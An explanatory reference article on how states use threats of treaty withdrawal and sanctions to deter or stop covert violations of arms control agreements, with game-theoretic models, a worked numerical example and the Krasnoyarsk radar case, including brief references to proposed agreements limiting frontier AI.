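# Threats of withdrawal and sanctions as enforcement in agreements on dangerous technology

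## What can states threaten when a party to an agreement cheats in secret?

Arms control agreements are treaties in which states promise to limit or give up certain weapons. Governments have concluded dozens of them since the middle of the twentieth century, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and missile defences. Researchers have begun to draft similar agreements for advanced artificial intelligence. Each party to such an agreement wants the others to comply, but might do even better by cheating in secret while they do.

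A covert programme is prohibited development that a party conducts in secret. The violator is the party that conducts it or that others suspect of conducting it, and an enforcer is a party that threatens or imposes a penalty. Short of war, enforcers can make two main threats. In an exit threat, they threaten to suspend or leave the agreement, and to resume what it forbids, unless the violator complies. In a sanction threat, they threaten economic, technological or diplomatic penalties unless the violator complies.

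The idea that these threats matter more than the inspectors goes back to Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when the debate over a proposed nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect a hidden test. Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat fears the consequences of detection rather than detection itself. If it expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from those consequences, even a perfect inspection system will not stop it. He made the argument to a wider public in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the article at length, including its warning that a violator may expect to "discourage,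 circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Iklé sorted the consequences of detection into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He expected little of world opinion, because people soon forget. He also doubted that the injured country would keep up political and economic penalties, since its government might not want to wreck larger plans over an evasion that had already succeeded.

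A firmer-sounding threat is military restoration, such as resuming tests if the other side has secretly done so. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator that escapes detection pulls ahead, and one that gets caught ends up where it would have been with no treaty. But losing the treaty hurts any state that gains from it, so a violator that would lose an open race has reason to fear the other side's withdrawal. This matters a good deal for exit threats, which are mostly threats of restoration. How much the violator has to fear depends on its no-deal outcome, meaning what it can expect if the agreement collapses.

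Iklé had more confidence in going beyond restoration. The enforcer would treat the cheating as evidence of hostile intent, abandon negotiated restraint, and build up its forces until the violator was worse off than before it cheated. This would require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" of heavier defence spending and the risk of a fiercer military competition. He thought that only an evident readiness to make both sacrifices would deter anyone, and Roberts reads him as pessimistic that governments would show it.

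### No central enforcer

The victim of a broken contract within a country can go to court, and bailiffs and police can enforce the ruling. Rules between states rest on consent, and the procedures for settling disputes are weak. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties begin and end, if a state announces that it is suspending a treaty because another party broke it, and that party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either can request a commission of five conciliators, which has another year to report and whose conclusions are not binding. Including the time to appoint the conciliators, more than two years can pass between the objection and the report.

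The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being an enforcer. Roberts describes its members as the court of last resort for cheating and withdrawal under the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they have the authority to use force against threats to peace. But each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution, so the council cannot punish any of them or a state they choose to shield. These five include the states best able to run a large covert programme. In practice, enforcement falls to the other parties to the agreement, if they are willing.

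### From protest to force

States may not want to threaten a party that cheats. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) studies four well-documented violations: German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's defiance of disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. It looks for responses ranging from inaction and accommodation, through diplomatic pressure and sanctions, to military action.

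Protest is the easiest response after doing nothing, and a determined violator can ignore it. When Hitler openly renounced the disarmament clauses of Versailles in 1935, the Allies only protested. Eight decades later, Obama administration officials repeatedly told Russia to end work on a cruise missile prohibited by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia would not acknowledge that the missile existed.

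A reciprocal suspension goes further. The enforcer stops performing some or all of its own obligations but leaves the treaty in place so that it can resume them later. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of non-compliance (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Russia did not need a neutral body to confirm the accusation before suspending.

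Suspending an agreement hurts the cheater only if the enforcing state has some use for what it is then free to build. The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969. Roberts points out that it was not going to make them again in response to Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, so a threat to do so would have been empty.

Withdrawal ends all the enforcer's obligations and, in a two-party treaty, the violator's too. This makes it an awkward punishment, because the violator may still have been respecting most of the limits and no longer has to respect any. The enforcer also loses any inspection rights the treaty gave it.

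Sanctions leave the treaty in force and penalize the violator through trade, finance or access to technology. They are only loosely more severe than withdrawal, since an embargo might well burden the enforcer less than an arms race would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement on AI, calls for enforcement to begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate if those fail. The main difficulty with sanctions is usually keeping a coalition together. Koch and colleagues found that in the Iraqi case, several members of the Security Council wanted to return to normal and profitable relations within a few years.

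The most extreme threat is force. Koch and colleagues judge that the threat of occupation or attack may have been the most effective inducement in three of their four cases. States followed through with an invasion only in Iraq, and the cost, they write, "was enormous". They acknowledge that their sample is biased, because a state had already cheated in every case they chose. The sample therefore cannot show how many governments considered a covert programme and decided against it.

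### Leaving lawfully

A threat to withdraw is stronger if the state making it can leave legally. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) cites a random sample of 142 agreements in which 60 per cent had an exit clause, although more than half of the security agreements had none. If a treaty has no such clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* by default prohibits withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a state must give twelve months' notice.

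Arms control treaties that have a withdrawal clause tend to attach a condition to it. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States or the Soviet Union could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to tell the other side what the events were. As Helfer notes, the departing state generally judges for itself whether such a condition is met. A rival's covert programme would be an obvious extraordinary event, but the wording also covers much else. When George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, he cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

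The state must also wait for its withdrawal to take effect. Most exit clauses require six or twelve months' notice, though the periods Finke collected vary widely among arms control treaties.

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |
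| New START (2010) | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for an agreement limiting AI | 4 months |

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction so far of a data centre for frontier AI. If a state outside the agreement starts building one, the parties need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead of that state.

A state that announces its withdrawal in response to cheating remains bound by its own obligations until the notice period ends, so it must keep holding back for months after accusing the other side. But it can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, which lets it use the notice as a deadline and offer to stay if the other side complies by then. North Korea revoked its first notice of withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, though in that case the suspected violator was the one leaving. Governments have also used withdrawal as pressure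 outside arms control. Helfer writes that the United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press their members to change course, and later rejoined.

A state whose treaty partner has cheated has another route that does not depend on an exit clause. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives it rights after a material breach, which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret factory for the prohibited weapon would clearly qualify, but a late declaration probably would not.

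The injured state's options then depend on the number of parties. If there are only two, it can terminate or suspend the treaty, in whole or in part. If there are more, termination requires the agreement of every party except the violator, and a state acting alone can only suspend. It may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it, or suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changes the position of all parties. A ban on a dangerous weapon is a good candidate for this wider suspension, because one secret arsenal alters every party's security.

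Some of the detailed rules affect how useful the threat is. The enforcer must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If it knows about the breach and carries on as though nothing had happened, it can lose the right to invoke it. During a suspension, the parties must also avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return, which is hard to reconcile with a crash programme to build what the treaty forbids.

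### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act that has not begun, and compellence uses a threat to stop or reverse one that has. Suppose two states, Aldria and Borland, agree never to build lasers for blinding satellites. When they sign, Aldria announces that if Borland ever builds such a laser, Aldria will leave the agreement and build its own. This is deterrence, and Borland complies by doing nothing. Four years later, Aldria's intelligence service finds a half-finished laser plant inside a Borland mountain, and Aldria gives Borland six months to take it apart. This is compellence, and to comply Borland must act by a deadline in front of inspectors, write off the money it spent, and more or less admit that it lied.

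Both threats must come with an assurance that a party which complies will escape the penalty. If Borland suspects that Aldria wants to leave anyway, it gains nothing by dismantling the plant and may as well finish the project. The threat must also be credible, which means that Aldria either would prefer to carry it out if the violation continued or has bound itself to do so.

A covert programme blurs the difference between deterring a violation and compelling a state to end one. While Aldria did not know about the plant, it believed that it was deterring Borland, but deterrence had already failed. Borland could have backed down most easily before it was exposed, because it could have closed the plant without anyone learning that the plant had existed.

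### What secrecy does to enforcement

Koch and colleagues observe that hiding a violation, or making it look ambiguous, may be easier than uncovering one. Whoever uncovers a violation must then convince others, and Roberts recalls several occasions when the United States could not. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many American allies came to think that Washington was muddling its evidence. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan but failed to persuade critics that anyone had been working on weapons there. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to support punitive measures.

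The technology can make the evidence even harder to interpret. The Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research and forbids offensive work, but the two can look much alike from outside a laboratory. Parties also differ in how much they care whether another party is cheating. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

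Iraq also shows that states can wrongly conclude that a party is still hiding weapons. Its government obstructed inspectors for years and left large gaps in its declarations, and the American and British governments took this as a sign of hidden stockpiles. After the 2003 invasion, coalition forces found that virtually all the prohibited weapons were gone. According to Koch and colleagues, Iraq had got rid of most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war without letting anyone verify it.

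A covert programme can advance while states argue about it. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk should have been an easy case. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, pointing outwards, and this huge structure was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced the wrong way. The United States still took some time to spot it, in 1983, and Soviet officials then offered explanations and compromises until September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. The United States could tolerate six years of argument because a radar is not a weapon. For other technologies, the response window (the time between the start of a covert programme and the point after which a response comes too late) may close before such an argument is settled.

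## When is a threat to punish cheating believed, and how strong must it be?

Punishing a violator usually hurts the enforcer too. A state that leaves a treaty gives up the other side's restraint, and a state that imposes sanctions loses trade. If the violator can see that the enforcer would be better off not punishing the violation, it has little reason to believe the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A state that threatens to fight back if attacked would want to do so anyway. But a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents of pay doesn't want to strike, either before or after the employer decides. It wants the employer to believe that it would, so that it never has to strike.

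A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the other side. Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of pedestrians who stop trucks by walking in front of them. Similarly, an enforcer that would suffer badly from a treaty's collapse can still deter a violator that is sure the enforcer would leave.

Once one side has broken the agreement, the threat can no longer prevent the violation, and Schelling points out that both sides then have an interest in getting out of the commitment. The enforcer is in a slightly better position with a covert programme, because it can still hope to stop work that is under way. But a violator that expects the enforcer to look for a way out will not be much afraid. The enforcer has to convince it beforehand that punishment would follow, either by removing its own way out or by showing that it would want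 to punish.

### Binding oneself in advance

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. A leader can tie her hands by arranging things so that she suffers only if she backs down. She might vow on television to leave a treaty unless the other side dismantles a plant, knowing that voters would punish her for breaking the vow. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A leader can also sink costs by spending money at once, whatever happens later, for example by mobilizing troops. The spending gives her no new reason to carry out the threat, but it suggests that she cares about the issue, since a leader who didn't care would have kept the money.

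In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon treats as a puzzle for his model. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a possible answer. Mobilizing troops costs money but also improves the chance of winning, so it combines features of both methods, and bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model. A state that keeps a closed weapons factory ready to reopen is in a similar position, because it pays for upkeep now and would gain more from leaving the treaty later.

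A state can also stake its reputation on a threat. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has future accidents to consider. Governments reason the same way when they say that giving in here would invite a challenge somewhere else. This works only if others can see both the threat and what came of it. If nobody outside the enforcer's intelligence service knows about a covert programme, the enforcer can ignore it without hurting its reputation. Publishing the evidence removes the temptation to do so, but may help the violator hide better next time.

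Another method is to give the decision to someone with less reason to hesitate. In 1949 Norway directed its officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Similarly, a law can oblige a government to impose sanctions. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a partial move in this direction by the World Trade Organization. Under the older trade rules, either party to a dispute could veto retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. Under the new rules, retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it.

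A rule of this kind must leave little room for judgement. Otherwise, the enforcer and the violator will both prefer whichever reading spares them the penalty. Schelling's example was Berlin. The Western powers had committed themselves firmly to their own sectors but only vaguely to the whole city, and when the Wall went up they decided that their obligation did not require force. He recommended attaching penalties to acts that everyone can see, even if those acts do little harm. In an arms agreement, it is much easier to establish that a state turned away an inspector than that it has a hidden factory.

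Dividing a large threat into small ones also makes it easier to believe. Schelling thought that a donor could hardly convince a recipient that it would end all aid over some misuse of funds, but could plausibly threaten to cut the aid a little each time. The first few cuts would make the threat of further cuts more believable. The recipient still has to be able to tell that its aid has been cut. In 1950, the American agency running the Marshall Plan promised more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others, but it had not yet set the basic amounts, so no country could have told whether its aid had been raised or cut. Sanctions are easy to divide in this way, but withdrawal from a treaty is not, so a violator can cheat in steps that are each too small for the other side to give up the treaty over.

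Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments almost never bind themselves to go to war, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong one. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 leaves its members some choice about whether to fight, and that no state has tried to make its threats more believable by letting a computer start a war. Leaders who want to strengthen a threat are more likely to sink costs than to tie their hands. This goes against Fearon's advice, though Reiter accepts that some hand-tying devices would work if states used them.

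Reiter's argument may apply only partly to treaty violations. A state can reverse a mistaken embargo more easily than a mistaken war, so it might accept a more automatic penalty. But the withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties make leaving optional rather than automatic.

### A punishment the enforcer would choose anyway

An enforcer does not need to bind itself in advance to punish a violator if it would still want to do so after catching the violator. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model punishment this way in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They wanted to explain why states spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, when agreements to limit arms could have left them all better off.

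In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. One state, called the violator even if it never cheats, could arm in secret. The other, the enforcer, either proposes a division or acts, at some loss to itself, to stop the violator gaining power. That action could be sanctions, air strikes, an invasion or an arms build-up of its own. The model treats all of these alike, so it covers both exit threats and sanction threats.

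If the violator accepts the proposed division, it secretly decides whether to spend the period trying to arm. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once, and it can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, the enforcer may still detect the attempt. Coe and Vaynman assume there are no false alarms, which is generous given the mistakes governments made about Iraq.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
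|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period's payoffs compared with this period's | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret work succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the enforcer detects an attempt that has not succeeded | To be calculated |
| k | Cost to the violator of one period of secret work | 0.2 |
| W | What the violator can expect, in total, once it has armed | W − V = 10 |
| V | What the violator can expect, in total, once punishment begins | W − V = 10 |
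| S | What the two states together gain from the deal, compared with the punishment | 4 or 2 |

Without a deal, the violator tries to arm, and the enforcer tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race, whichever it prefers. Under a deal, the violator stays unarmed in return for a larger share. If the enforcer detects an attempt to arm, the deal ends permanently and both sides act as they would have without it.

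Let D be what the violator can expect in total under the deal. If it complies, it can look forward to D from the next period, which is worth δD today. If it cheats, it pays k now and has a chance λ of getting W. If the attempt fails, it gets V when the enforcer detects it and keeps D when the enforcer doesn't. So it complies if

δD ≥ −k + δ[λW + (1−λ)(τV + (1−τ)D)]

which rearranges to

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)](D − V) ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

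D − V is what the violator loses if the deal ends. It can't be larger than S, because the enforcer would then be giving away more than it gains and would do better to break the deal itself. Putting S in place of D − V gives Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections, in which the enforcer relies on its own satellites and spies:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is what the violator can expect to gain from a period of cheating, minus the cost of the work. The left side is what it can expect to lose, which includes λ because a violator that succeeds in arming also gives up the rewards of the deal.

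This punishment is credible because nobody has to act against their own interests to carry it out. After the enforcer detects the programme, each side expects the other to behave as if there were no deal. The violator arms. The enforcer, expecting this, withdraws its concessions, and it also fights or builds up its own forces if it prefers that to doing nothing. Neither side can gain by being the only one to return to the old terms.

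In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman prove that the enforcer cannot credibly threaten anything worse under such a deal than what would happen without one. If that outcome is war or an arms race, a violator facing harsher treatment would choose the war or the race instead. If the enforcer would tolerate open arming without a deal, it can't convincingly threaten a stronger response when the deal breaks down. A threat to exit is therefore weak when everyone knows that the state making it would not join an arms race.

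The punishment in this model is only the restoration that Iklé described, but it can be enough if the deal was worth a lot to the violator. The limit on the reward also assures a potential violator that the enforcer has no reason to end the deal while the other side complies, because the enforcer never promises more than it would want to keep providing.

The enforcer needs better detection if secret work is likely to succeed quickly (a higher λ) or would greatly shift the balance of power (a higher W − V). Coe and Vaynman expect a technically advanced country to need closer monitoring under a complete ban on nuclear weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because a few secret warheads matter more when the other side expects none. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, since ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

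### Inspections that reveal too much

If the enforcer's own intelligence isn't good enough, the violator can let inspectors in, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the violator was arming, some imperfect level of inspection would always make a deal possible.

Inspectors who search a base for prohibited missiles also learn how to attack the base. They may recruit informants or notice that the army is short of fuel. The enforcer then expects to do better in a conflict and may prefer starting one to keeping the deal. A violator that foresees this keeps the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

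In the model, there is a limit to how much inspectors can safely learn. The enforcer could use their knowledge to attack, and the violator could expel them and arm openly. If what the enforcer could get by attacking and what the violator could get by arming add up to more than there is to divide, no division will keep both states in the deal.

How much inspectors learn depends on what they have to look at. A ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, can be checked by visiting a few large plants that operate slowly. Checking a ban on turning that material into warheads is much more intrusive, because the work is small-scale and quick, can pass for tests of ordinary explosives, and could take place on any of a country's military bases. Inspectors also have fewer secrets to stumble on in a country where civilian firms own the sites and newspapers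 already report on the army.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, including the dispute over Iraq's weapons. Between the world wars, France demanded inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear they would reveal its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could track without inspections. These cases are good evidence that governments worried about what inspectors would learn, but weaker evidence that they would have reached a deal without that worry, since these rivals had other reasons to distrust each other.

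### A worked example

The values in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real technology. With δ at 0.95, everything the two states could ever divide is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Arming would therefore gain the violator 10, half of that total, compared with being punished. The violator's expected gain from a period of cheating, which is the right side of the condition, is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.75.

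If S is 4, the left side is 0.95 × 4 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.38 + 3.42τ. This reaches 0.75 when τ is about 0.11, so the enforcer needs to catch about one failed attempt in nine. If the deal is worth half as much, so that S is 2, the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ and τ has to be about 0.33, three times as high.

Even such poor detection can deter a violator. When S is 4, a violator gains 6 compared with complying if it arms successfully, and loses 4 if the enforcer catches it. Each period of work also lowers its payoff by 0.2. If it kept working until it succeeded or was caught, it would have roughly an even chance of success, and its expected gain from the whole project would be zero.

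These results assume that the enforcer gives the violator the entire surplus. If S is 4 and the enforcer keeps half, the violator has only 2 to lose, and τ has to be 0.33. An enforcer that keeps more of the surplus when the two sides sign the agreement will need better detection later.

Both values of S also depend on the assumption that the no-deal outcome is war or an arms race. If the enforcer would tolerate the arming instead, the deal saves only the expected cost of the arming itself, which is k/(1 − δ(1−λ)), or about 1.4 here.

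In the example, the transparency–security trade-off also limits how much inspections can raise the enforcer's expected payoff from a conflict. The deal fails if they raise it by more than about 3.2 when S is 4, or about 1.2 when S is 2.

Coe and Vaynman assume that the periods in their model are short, so that the violator can't get far before the enforcer reacts. If the enforcer reacts slowly, each period must represent a longer time, and more secret work fits into it. If this raises λ from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, then with S at 4 the enforcer needs a τ of about 0.57. If λ is above about 0.42, even certain detection is not enough, because the violator is too likely to finish before anyone can respond.

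### If the enforcer might not punish

So far the enforcer has always punished whatever it detected. Real enforcers often don't, as when the Allies only protested at German rearmament in 1935. The next step is this reference's own extension of the model. Let q be the chance, as the violator sees it, that the enforcer punishes a programme it has detected, and suppose that otherwise the deal simply carries on. The violator then fears detection followed by punishment, which has a probability of qτ, so qτ replaces τ:

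δ[λ + qτ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The λ at the start of the brackets stays the same, because a violator that succeeds in arming ends the old bargain whatever the enforcer decides.

| S | q | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Impossible (above 1) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Impossible (above 1) |

Better detection can make up for a hesitant enforcer, but only to a point. With S at 4 and q at 0.3, the enforcer has to catch more than a third of failed attempts instead of a ninth. With q at 0.1, no inspection system would be enough, because the violator would expect to gain from cheating even if caught every time. Iklé made this point about perfect inspection systems.

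In practice, q and τ are not independent. An intercepted phone call may convince the enforcer's intelligence service but not its allies or its parliament, in which case the chance of detection is high but the chance of punishment stays low. Photographs and samples brought back by inspectors can raise both.

### More demanding agreements need heavier penalties

According to Downs and colleagues, a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as cheating would benefit it. The punishment doesn't have to match the violation or the harm to the other party, even though that might seem fair.

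In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each has to threaten two periods of renewed high tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if each threatens to abandon the treaty for ever, they can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

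Scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. Chayes and Chayes blamed most violations on unclear wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and preferred consultation to punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that states comply because they mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for example, let each side increase its long-range missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues compare this kind of compliance to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

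The treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms reductions are hard to reconcile with this argument, because they required real cuts but had no enforcement provisions. Because Downs and colleagues measure those cuts against the plans of a Soviet Union that no longer exists, they suspect that the treaties were less demanding than they look. That is plausible but hard to prove. A ban on a technology that could give one state a decisive lead would in any case be very demanding, and there are few examples of states keeping such a ban without fearing punishment.

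### Bargaining after the violation

Heavier penalties allow more demanding agreements, but a threat to end cooperation forever is hard to believe, because both sides could do better than that after a violation. Suppose that in the worked example the enforcer detects a failed attempt. The violator is still unarmed, and a new deal would still be worth 4 to the two of them together, so they have reason to sign one. A violator that expects this will not fear a permanent breakdown.

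Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, sets a stricter test for credible punishment than whether each enforcer would punish if the others did. The enforcers must also, as a group, prefer punishing to overlooking the violation or negotiating something milder. He argues that diplomats meet face to face, so they can be expected to find any alternative they all prefer.

A threat to withdraw if another country cheats becomes harder to make credible as the number of countries grows. Suppose that cooperating costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. If three countries cooperate, each gains 1. If one of them stops, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so their threat to stop as well is credible. If four countries cooperate, each gains 3. If one of them stops, the other three still gain 1 each by continuing and would gain nothing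 if they stopped too. They therefore keep cooperating, and the fourth country gets a benefit of 6 at no cost.

Barrett had problems such as the ozone layer in mind. A country that pollutes in response to a polluter gains only by saving the cost of restraint. But if a rival is building a prohibited weapon, the enforcer may want the same weapon for its own defence. It would then carry out a threat to leave the agreement for the sake of its security, whatever it thought about punishment. The enforcer has less self-interested reason to impose sanctions, because it loses trade without gaining a weapon, although sanctions may slow the violator down.

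A new deal need not weaken deterrence either, because its terms can serve as the punishment. If the enforcer takes all of the surplus and leaves the violator with no more than V, the violator loses as much as it would from a complete breakdown, and neither side has to pay for an arms race. But if the violator expects to recover 70 per cent of what it had, it has only 30 per cent to lose. By the same extension of the model, the enforcer then needs a τ of about 0.36, the same as if it punished only three in ten detected programmes.

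Similarly, in Barrett's repeated game, a country that has cheated must cooperate for a while without getting cooperation in return. In an arms agreement, this could mean stricter inspections or deeper cuts for the violator alone. The violator will hold out for something closer to the old terms, so the enforcer can insist on worse ones only if it can tolerate having no deal in the meantime.

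## Has threatening to leave a treaty made a violator comply?

The United States has twice accused Moscow of breaking a two-party arms treaty and then raised the possibility of leaving it. The first time, the Soviet Union gave in and demolished the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the second time, Russia kept its cruise missile and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty collapsed. One explanation is that a threat to leave works only if the violator values the other side's restraint more than its own violation.

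A short calculation makes this more exact. Let r be what the enforcer's restraint is worth to the violator, and f what the forbidden programme is worth to it. Let p be the chance that the enforcer leaves if the violation continues, and a the chance that it leaves even if the violator complies. Suppose also that a violator that complies loses its programme for good. Complying is then worth (1 − a)r. Carrying on is worth f + (1 − p)r, because the violator keeps its programme either way but keeps the enforcer's restraint only if the enforcer stays. Complying is better if

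(p − a)r > f

If a violator is certain that the enforcer will leave the treaty if it carries on and stay if it complies, it will comply as long as it values the enforcer's restraint more than its own programme. If it is less certain of either, the restraint has to be worth more to it. For example, if it sees a 60 per cent chance of exit if it carries on and a 20 per cent chance if it complies, complying lowers the chance of exit by only 40 percentage points. It will then comply only if the restraint is worth more than two and a half times as much to it as the programme.

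### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet leadership reportedly decided to build the radar in 1979. According to Koch and colleagues, most former Soviet officials say it was meant to close a gap in early warning of missile attacks. A lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without proper road and rail links. These officials say the government knew the Krasnoyarsk radar would break the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality.

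The Pentagon suspected that the Krasnoyarsk radar was part of a plan for a nationwide missile defence. A country can make interceptor missiles and launchers in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but a large radar takes five to seven years to build and cannot be hidden from satellites. The treaty restricted such radars so that each side would have years of warning if the other began to build a nationwide defence. If the Pentagon was right, the violation was worth much more to Moscow than the savings on construction.

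For several years, the United States threatened very little. In May 1986, Reagan responded to Soviet violations in general by ceasing to observe the limits of SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. He also promised not to deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements a prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions.

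The threat became more serious in the summer of 1988, when the Reagan administration debated whether to declare the radar a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the treaty. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, national security adviser Colin Powell told Reagan that his advisers were split. Twenty senators had written to urge a declaration. Opponents of a declaration replied that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might look weak.

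On 8 August 1988, the Reagan White House demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar "without further delay and without condition" (Reagan Library, 1988). If the Soviet Union did not comply, the White House threatened only to consider declaring a material breach and to have the Pentagon draw up possible responses. A review of the ABM Treaty in Geneva ended without agreement at the end of the month. The United States then announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States never declared a material breach.

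The Soviet leaders' offers suggest that they were afraid of losing the ABM Treaty. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev proposed that both sides give up their right to withdraw from it for a time. In November 1987, six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on the Krasnoyarsk radar, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They first suggested a mutual freeze on work at Krasnoyarsk and at American radars in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if neither side left the treaty for ten years.

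Moscow offered to dismantle the radar in July 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to a recommendation that month by Reagan's advisers to declare a material breach. The threat probably only hastened a concession that the Soviet leaders had already prepared. According to the American record of the talks, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, George Shultz, in September that the "old proposal" to dismantle the radar in return for a period of non-withdrawal still stood.

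The Soviet Union was therefore willing to trade the radar for a few more years of American restraint. Koch and colleagues cite William Odom's history of the Soviet military, in which he found that Soviet leaders had welcomed the ABM Treaty because a race in missile defences would have slowed their production of offensive missiles. The United States also had a use for freedom from the treaty's limits, because Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a large programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, in 1983.

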